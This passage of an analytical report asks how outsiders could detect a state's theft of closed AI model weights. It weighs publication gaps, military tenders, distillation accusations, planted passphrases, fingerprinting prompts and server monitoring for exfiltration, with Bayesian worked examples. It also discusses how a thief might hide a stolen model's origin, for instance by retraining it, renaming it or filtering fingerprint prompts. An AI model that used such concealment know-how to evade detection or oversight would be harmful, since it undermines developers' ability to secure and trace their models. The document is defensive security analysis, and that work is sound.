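The think tanks probably sped up restrictions that were already coming. Brussee cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets administration that discussed foreign open-source intelligence at length and warned that big data blurred the line between secret and public information.

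Publishing a report that cites an open database can make the database close sooner. Suppose a database has a 2 per cent chance of closing each month, so that its expected remaining life is 50 months. If a widely read report raises the chance to 5 per cent, the expected life falls to 20 months. Analysts then have a report whose sources others can check, but lose 30 months of new records on average.

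Probasco and colleagues quoted the PLA's notices but omitted the citations, because the notices were offline and sensitive, and invited readers to contact them with questions. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the translations or the context. This is a loss, since a reader could find Cheung's misplaced endnotes only because Cheung had published them. The omission also protects less than it seems to, because the PLA wrote the notices and its officers could recognise the quoted request to control more than 80 airborne assets at once without a citation.

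People in China who help foreign analysts face a more serious risk. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spies were paying people to take photographs and collect data at military and technology exhibitions, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). Brussee notes that information can be a state secret under Chinese law without being labeled as one, so a helper can't always tell whether sending a document abroad is legal. An analyst may have to conceal how she obtained the document even when she wants others to check it.

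### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The absence of documents is sometimes evidence. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms can split (undergo fission) spontaneously. Two years later, while serving in the armed forces, Flyorov looked for newer work on fission in foreign journals. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. He concluded that the Germans and the Western Allies were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov and, when he got no reply, to Stalin.

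Flyorov was right about the American and British work and about the silence being deliberate. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) recounts that one group of physicists tried to restrict publication on chain reactions in the spring of 1939, but more than a year passed before such efforts succeeded.

His letter may not have mattered much, however. In *Georgy Flerov*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence also had better evidence, including estimates that Flyorov could not have learned from a gap in the journals. In a 2018 interview with the museum, the historian David Holloway describes how a spy passed a British report to Moscow in October 1941. By the report's estimate, a bomb would take about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two or three years of work.

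Moscow did nothing with the British report at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a uranium project on 28 September 1942, after he received separate information about German work.

### When an AI laboratory stops publishing

Such an inference works only if the analyst knows how often a specific group used to publish and can rule out ordinary reasons for it to stop. Flyorov's case came close to meeting both conditions. He knew the field well, and the journals still reached him with only the nuclear articles missing, according to the website Scientific Russia. A general wartime decline in physics publishing would not easily explain a gap in one subject.

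The analyst can calculate whether a gap is longer than chance would produce. If a group publishes λ papers a year at random times, the probability of none in *T* years is

P(0) = e^(−λ*T*)

If a group publishes papers independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability that it publishes none in *T* years by chance is e^(−λ*T*), which falls below 1 per cent once *T* exceeds 4.6/λ. A company that normally publishes 12 papers a year would reach that point after about five months without one. A military team that publishes two a year would take 2.3 years. If the team's papers also take one to two years to appear in print, old work will continue to come out after it stops submitting new papers, and an outsider would notice the silence three to four years after it began.

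A gap in publication that chance can't explain may still have an innocent cause. AI companies guard their training methods and data as trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Suppose the probability that a company stops publishing its methods is 0.4 if it runs stolen weights and 0.3 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so if a company stopped publishing, the probability that it runs stolen weights would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Even this small increase may be too large, because a company with stolen weights would have a reason to keep publishing so that its models looked like its own work.

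An analyst can also mistake her own loss of access for silence. A foreigner counting the theses available on CNKI would have seen the supply stop on 1 April 2023, although Chinese students were still writing them.

A drop in publishing on one narrow subject would be more informative if the same people kept publishing on everything else and their rivals abroad continued with that subject. Even then, publicity can be the cause. If PLA researchers stop writing about the distillation of American models after July 2026, the most likely reason is that Reuters and Jamestown reported on their papers that month.

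### Exaggerated and planted records

Some published records are false, and others may be.

| Misleading record | Status in AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier falsifies its bid | Documented | The PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust in February 2026 |
| Developers present someone else's model as their own | Documented | Llama3-V, in 2024 |
| Authors cite papers that don't exist | Documented | Papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 |
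| An official requests a system because it is fashionable | Conjecture, but plausible | A rise in requests for DeepSeek during 2025 |
| A government plants a false document | Conjecture | No known case |

On 8 February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-employee supplier of DeepSeek systems, from all military tenders for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) presents the case as an example of suppliers overstating what they can do. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the false materials could have concerned the company's staff or finances, and Sun doesn't report that any of its DeepSeek systems failed. Still, analysts should not rely on a supplier's description of its own product.

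Researchers may exaggerate too. Sun repeats a claim from Xi'an Technological University that a DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The university's researchers thought this would take military planners 48 hours, or about 17 seconds per scenario. Unless the researchers had a very large staff in mind, the scenarios must have been too simple to need much planning.

Officials have a motive to request fashionable systems because China's leaders have made AI in warfare a priority, but no one has shown that a particular officer requested DeepSeek for this reason. Sun recommends checking whether a supplier wins repeat contracts and has verified deliveries, which would help separate working systems from "procurement theater".

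Planting a fake tender would be an awkward way to deceive foreigners, since real Chinese companies would spend time and money bidding for it. Removing information is easier. MERICS found that after foreign researchers used population data from Xinjiang as evidence of human rights abuses, at least three local governments took down their reports and later reposted them without the sensitive parts.

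Too much suspicion can also mislead. Beria distrusted the material from his British spies partly because it seemed too good, but their report on the bomb was genuine.

### How analysts check the record

The simplest precaution is to save every document the day it is found. MERICS found that only 78 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked within two years of publication. If links kept failing at that rate, 54 per cent would work after five years. When a page won't open, an analyst can try connections in several countries, as Brussee did, before concluding that someone has deleted or blocked it.

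She can also prove that she saved a document without making the document public. A program can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. If she publishes the hash with her report, a reviewer who later sees the file can confirm that she hasn't changed it since. This eases the publishing dilemma, but it doesn't prove where the document came from. A copy that a public web archive collected directly from the PLA's website would be better evidence of its origin.

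Confirmation should come from a record that someone else created for a different purpose. A supplier writes its own bid, website and job advertisements, so agreement among them adds little. A paper by military researchers who had independently tested the supplier's system would add much more.

Analysts should publish searches that found nothing. If an analyst reads a random sample of *n* notices and finds no request for a closed American model, she can be 95 per cent confident that such requests make up less than about 3/*n* of the collection. For a sample of 9,000 notices, that limit is about one in 3,000. Readers can use the result only if she gives her search terms and dates, and lists the sites she couldn't open.

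Wu and colleagues searched job advertisements for signs of rented foreign computing and found none. Because they had published this result, readers could see that job advertisements were a poor place to look when Moonshot's dependence on such computing later came out.

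## Which signals would reveal stolen weights, and how soon?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's closed weights. Without confirmed cases, nobody can measure how often or how quickly outsiders notice such thefts, so any estimate has to come from related cases.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Two large official accusations have followed, both concerning the models' outputs. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and in November a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee made similar charges. The November report has a classified annex, so its public part may not contain everything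 the committees know.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, counts differently. It lists at least one leading model, and arguably two, as having leaked irreversibly: Meta's first LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. The two counts are compatible. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before it spread, and an employee of a customer that already had the file leaked Miqu. Taking Miqu was arguably theft, but there is no sign that a state was behind either leak.

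Loose use of the word "theft" makes weight theft look better documented than it is. The chairmen of the House committees write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence", but they describe evidence of harvested outputs. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation". *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, describes the aim of model theft as obtaining a functionally identical copy, but a very good distilled model might also fit that description. An analyst who searched the news for stolen AI models would mostly find reports of distillation.

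The lack of confirmed cases is also only weak evidence that the weights are safe. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that assessments placed both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said that even the third level is well below what they would need against China. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian security firm had broken into OpenAI. The break-in doesn't show that they could have reached its weights, but a state could assign far more people to an attack.

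Suppose thieves have taken closed weights *k* times, and each theft independently had a probability *d* of public confirmation by now. The probability of seeing no confirmed case is

P(0) = (1 − *d*)^*k*

With three thefts and a *d* of 0.2, the chance that none would be detected is 51 per cent, so today's empty record would be unsurprising. With a *d* of 0.8, the chance is 0.8 per cent. The empty record is therefore strong evidence against several thefts that were easy to detect, but very weak evidence against several that were well hidden.

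Even a developer that discovers a theft may not announce it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its employees and board that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. The press reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff were told. A theft of weights would be much more serious, and OpenAI might well have treated it differently, but the same reasoning could justify silence if the thief took no customer data.

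Published research on detection mostly concerns the developer's own computers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who controls the server that runs the model and has to get the weights out through it. The defender benefits because the weights are large and the server's normal traffic is predictable, but the enormous number of user requests gives the thief cover. A thief who could smuggle out only a gigabyte a day would need about 1,000 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which would be obsolete by then. Monitoring a server this way requires data that only the developer has. RAND's study does not cover what to do after weights are stolen.

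### What each use would leave in public

A thief can use stolen weights in four main ways. The lags in this table are estimates based on the cases discussed below.

| Use | First open trace | Publication lag | Discovery lag | Likely to be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use on a military or intelligence network | A server order, or nothing | None if the order precedes use; otherwise years | 4 to 25 months, as for the known tenders | DeepSeek or Qwen on an isolated network |
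| A company's own research, or teaching its own model | The company's next model | 3 to 12 months | Weeks to arouse suspicion, perhaps never to confirm it | Distillation, leaked ideas or good research |
| A public service under a domestic name | The service | None after launch | A day to many months | A distilled model or a renamed open-weight one |
| Derived weights posted for download | The file | None after posting | Days, if the developer tests it | A version of an open-weight model |

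Military use is the hardest to detect because the user needs so little from outside. RAND names only two requirements for abusing a stolen model: computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, 1,000 officers each using 100,000 tokens a day would cost less than $500 a day in total, and the servers needed would be a routine order.

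A state would also gain more from secrecy than from showing the model off. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post by Banerjee, argues that exposure would harm the thief diplomatically and lead the developer to tighten its security, so the thief might get only one chance. Banerjee adds that he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is difficult. Either way, the first public sign of such a theft might well come from a court case, a defector or the developer rather than from the military user's own records.

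### When a company keeps the model to itself

A company with a stolen model could have it write code, plan experiments and grade the attempts of a model in training. Banerjee thinks this is most valuable when the developer has not yet released the model. He imagines a future GPT-8 that makes AI research at OpenAI five times as fast, and a lagging country that steals it to speed up its own research by the same factor.

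Outsiders would first see the effect when the company released its next model. A large training run typically takes about three months, so the effect might appear within that time if the company used the stolen model only to improve one already in training, and after a year if it started from scratch. Even then, the gain might be too small to notice. Suppose a company seven months behind the frontier normally keeps pace with it, and the stolen model doubles its speed. After three months it would be four months behind. Within days of Kimi K3's release, estimates of how far it trailed the frontier ranged from three to eight months, so a three-month gain could easily fall within the margin of error.

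A real gain could also have explanations other than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the theft of new training methods, designs and practical know-how. Such ideas are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the experts consulted for the study considered it highly feasible even for weak adversaries to obtain them through people. A company that learned a valuable method this way could make a better model without copying any weights. Access to a model's weights also reveals some of the ideas behind it. If a thief used those ideas to train a new model, its weights would not match the stolen ones.

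Odd traits in the rival's model could still be evidence of theft if it shared them with a model never released to the public. An outsider can't distil a model without its answers, and an unreleased model's answers are not on the web. If a Chinese model repeated dozens of rare mistakes made only by an unreleased American one, theft would be a much better explanation than ordinary distillation. Only the American developer could recognise the mistakes, and it would have to rule out leaked training data and copies of the answers from employees or early customers.

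Similar skill is not enough to show that a model's weights were stolen. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had seemed too dangerous for general release. Britain's AI Security Institute had already found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a five-month gap can be explained without theft. The committees do not allege that anyone stole the weights.

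### When the public can use the model

A thief who sells access to a stolen model lets anyone with an account test it, including the victim. Banerjee thinks a state would make no money this way because the original developer has more chips and could charge less. This argument is less convincing for China, where the American companies restrict access to their services and so would not compete with a domestic copy on equal terms. The thief would still have to compete with cheap Chinese models.

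Cursor's Composer 2 shows how quickly a hidden base model can be identified. Cursor launched it on 19 March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). The next day, Moonshot confirmed that the base model was its Kimi K2.5, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced. But Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5 and had left part of the model's name in the service's data, whereas a thief would have reason to hide the source more carefully.

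Other renamed models stay hidden for longer. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are widespread in American products but that much of this use is hard to track. Their investigation took seven months and included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer. Outside analysts can't demand documents, and Chinese companies would have little reason to answer American analysts.

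A developer has better options if it prepared for a theft. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, which the developer could later try on a suspicious service. This test would separate theft from distillation better than a watermark in the text, because a student model learns from answers to ordinary questions and would be very unlikely to learn the response to a phrase nobody had typed. If the developer had published a hash of the phrase before the suspicious service launched, it could reveal the phrase to prove that it had not invented the test afterwards. But further training might erase the response, so its absence would not rule out theft.

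A developer that had planted nothing could look for natural fingerprints. Hu and colleagues design prompts on which a base model is slightly more likely to output one of two randomly chosen words, then check whether the suspect model favors the same words. They tested 463 further-trained and 230 compressed versions of five open base models. The test identified most of them and almost never flagged an unrelated model, even when it used only text output. Most of the versions it missed had lost much of their general ability, which a thief would want to avoid. A real case would be harder because the operator could filter strange prompts, and because the developer would need to know how often the test flags distilled models.

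### When the weights are on the internet

Weights are easiest to test when someone posts them publicly, and Miqu is the closest real example. An anonymous user posted the file on 28 January 2024, according to TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024), and Mistral's chief executive confirmed its origin three days later. Users noticed the model because it scored unusually well, close to GPT-4 on one test, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model also carried a watermark. This may have helped Mistral recognise the copy.

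An unremarkable model would attract less attention. A thief could shrink and retrain a closed model, then post it under a plausible name among the many modified versions of Qwen. The closed model's developer could identify it within hours of downloading it, but would first need a reason to choose that file. If the developer automatically compared every popular new upload with its own weights, it could find even an unremarkable model within days.

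A government has little reason to post stolen weights. Banerjee finds it easier to imagine activists who believe that all models should be free doing so, but doubts that they could break into a leading laboratory. Outsiders could detect posting faster than any other use of the weights, but it is probably the use a state is least likely to choose.

### How long the known cases took

In this table, publication lags for papers are counted from the release of the foreign model, because no one knows when the team began using it. Some lags for other records cover different intervals, which are listed in the table.

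| Record | Case | Publication lag | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | ChatBIT, if built on Llama 2 | At most 11 months | 5 months |
| Paper | PLA Unit 96941, using GPT-3.5 | At most about 32 months | About 1 year |
| Paper | Xidian University, using InstructGPT | At most about 30 months | About 2 years |
| Patent | Military applications from late 2024 | Less than 9 months from filing to Haver's reading | Included in those 9 months |
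| Tender | Military requests for AI models or chips to run them | Notices appear before delivery | From 4 months (DeepSeek for a cyber range, July 2026) to 25 months (GLM on an office network, October 2024) |
| Job advertisements | Six Chinese AI companies | Unknown | 1 day after collection |
| Job advertisements | Front companies in Hainan | Unknown | Unknown; exposure came 8 to 9 years after the alleged hacking began |
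| Career | Linwei Ding's appearance in Beijing | 18 months after copying began | 1 to 2 months for Google, 4 for the public |
| Model dispute | Llama3-V and Pangu Pro MoE | None after release | Days |
| Model dispute | Composer 2 | None after launch | 1 day |
| Model dispute | Miqu | At most 4 months from finished model to posting | 3 days to confirmation |

Most of the publication lags are probably lower bounds on how long stolen weights would take to come to light. The ChatBIT team wanted credit for its work, the military buyers wanted bids, and Ding wanted investors, but someone running stolen weights would have reasons to delay or avoid such disclosures. The exception is the papers, whose lags may overstate how long those teams took, since a team could have started a year after the model came out.

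The discovery lags for papers and tenders are closer to upper bounds because they include months in which no one was looking. Analysts could shorten them by searching new records every day. The lags in the model disputes are lower bounds because the accused left revealing names, code or skills in their products. The one-day figure for job advertisements measures how fast analysts can publish, and nobody was looking for stolen weights in the advertisements.

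The table also omits cases with very long lags because they have not come to light yet. If half of all thefts surface within five years, at a constant rate, a theft from mid-2025 would have about a 19 per cent chance of surfacing by December 2026. The Hainan case suggests that five years may be too short.

Official accusations of distillation have also been slow, even though governments and providers can see private records. The joint advisory of September 2026 dates the Chinese campaigns from at least late 2024, so full official attribution took almost two years.

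The advisory's dates are not reliable enough for a finer estimate. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns.

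### How soon a stolen model goes out of date

Open-weight models are about three months behind the closed frontier on general tests and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a stolen copy of a public frontier model would lose its advantage over free models within about three to seven months. Only the model disputes in the table came to light within three months of a model's release. The quickest report of a tender came four months after the notice, which might still be soon enough for a model used in hacking. In the quickest case involving a paper, the outside report came about 15 months after the model's release.

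Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give another measure of how quickly stolen weights lose value. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, after 15 months a rival could train an equal model from scratch with a little over a quarter of the original computing. Many companies could afford to make such a model by the time the report exposed the theft.

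*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for security research, puts the possible loss from a theft higher, at "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with a three-month gap for a model already on sale. It is more plausible for an unreleased model that speeds up research, because the thief could use it to develop better methods and models, and would still have those after the stolen model became obsolete. A thief who still had access to the developer's computers could also take each new model as it appeared. Discovering the theft after the first stolen model had become worthless would then still matter, because it could end that access.

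### A worked example

An analyst is investigating a strong new model and has found no match for it among the open-weight models. She thinks there is a 68 per cent chance that the company trained it independently, a 30 per cent chance that it distilled a closed American model, and a 2 per cent chance that it used stolen weights. These probabilities are illustrative.

She asks the model who made it, and it names an American company. This happens with 5 per cent of independently trained models, she assumes, because they have read other chatbots' conversations on the web, and with 50 per cent of distilled or stolen ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of theft is now

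(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.68 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50) = 0.010 / 0.194 ≈ 5.2 per cent

The American company then compares the model's weights with its own and finds a match. She assumes that this comparison would find a match for 90 per cent of stolen models and 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Trained independently | Distilled | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 68% | 30% | 2% |
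| Chance that the model names a US maker | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after that answer | 17.5% | 77.3% | 5.2% |
| Chance of a weight-level match | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Probability after both results | 0.4% | 1.6% | 98.0% |

The model's answer more than doubled the probability of theft, but only by making independent training less likely. Distillation remained 15 times as likely as theft. Even without that answer, the match would have raised the probability of theft from 2 per cent to 95 per cent.

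Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave such an answer, calling itself Claude in the Chinese distillation study that Cheung cites. But that study used adversarial prompts, which probably also make a model without stolen weights more likely to give the wrong name. An analyst who used such prompts should therefore raise the 5 per cent figure, which would make the answer even less informative.

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent under each hypothesis. For example, if the model is stolen, whether it names an American maker must not affect the chance of a match. This is only roughly true, because a thief who retrained the model heavily might remove both the name and the match. A stolen model that still gives the name would then be more likely to match, and 90 per cent would be slightly too low, but the conclusion would not change.

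The false-match rate matters much more. If it were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the final probability of theft would be 83 per cent, which is too low for a serious public accusation. The best weight-based tests have far lower calculated error rates, but a mislabelled file or a faulty program could easily cause more errors than chance. A second laboratory should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

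The second test also requires access to the suspect model's weights. If the model is available only as a service, the American company can test for a passphrase or fingerprint in the model's answers instead. If the model runs on an isolated military network, no outside test is possible, and the analyst is left at 2 per cent rather than 5 because she could not have asked the question either.

### Ranking the signals

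This ranking starts with the signals that best distinguish theft from distillation. Each time is measured from the event in brackets and assumes that someone is looking for the signal.

| Signal | How well it separates theft from distillation | Speed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a closed model's weights | Almost completely | Days (posting of the suspect's weights) | The closed model's developer |
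| Secret passphrase or fingerprint in the answers | Very well, if further training has not erased it | Days (launch of a service) | The closed model's developer |
| Rare traits of an unreleased model | Well, if its answers have not leaked | Weeks (launch or posting) | The unreleased model's developer |
| Measurements from inside a closed model | Well | One to three years (the experiment) | Specialists who read the paper |
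| Tender for a closed model on an isolated network | Fairly well, if no licence explains it | Days (publication of the notice) | Anyone |
| Sudden rise in capability | Poorly for large companies, better for very small ones | Weeks (release of the model) | Anyone, with private tests |
| Chip orders, job advertisements and careers | Hardly | Days to years (publication of the record) | Anyone |
| Silence in publications | Hardly | Months to years (the last paper) | Anyone |
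| Model names an American maker | Not at all | Minutes (launch or posting) | Anyone |

The fastest signal is the model's answer when asked who made it, followed by tenders, advertisements and tests on a released model. Papers and silence are the slowest. Outsiders have plenty of fast signals, but most of those that distinguish theft well from other explanations require a closed developer's cooperation. A revealing tender is the exception, but none has come to light.

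Outsiders mostly have weak signals, which can provide stronger evidence when combined. Six independent signals, each twice as likely under theft as under the alternatives, would together have a likelihood ratio of 64 and raise an initial suspicion of 2 per cent to 57 per cent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies the same principle to security engineering. It describes a method that adds up small anomalies in a server's responses until the total justifies an alarm, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false one. The investigators in Hainan also built their case from advertisements and contacts that proved little separately.

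Weak signals can also help a developer choose which companies to test, even if they prove nothing. The developer can't compare its weights by hand with every model on the internet or send investigators after every service, but public records cost little to search. A company with few chips, no training staff and an excellent model is a sensible one to test first, and a false alarm at that stage wastes a few hours of computing.

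But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had a large supply of traffic from servers they could trust, which showed how often harmless anomalies occur. Analysts of foreign laboratories have no such baseline. They also have no confirmed thefts to study, so they have to guess how likely each signal would be if weights had been stolen, and small errors multiply. If an analyst gives six worthless signals a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, her estimate of the probability of theft rises from 2 per cent to 19 per cent. The signals may also share a cause. A company that has just raised a lot of money will order Nvidia servers, hire inference engineers and release a better model, and an analyst who treated these as three independent clues would overstate the evidence for theft.

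The Hainan investigators also had an advantage, since they already knew the hacking group existed and had technical evidence tying it to the island. With stolen weights, most of the available clues are about as likely to appear after distillation as after theft, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A hundred clues with a ratio of exactly 1 would leave the analyst in the worked example where she started, with distillation 15 times as likely as theft.
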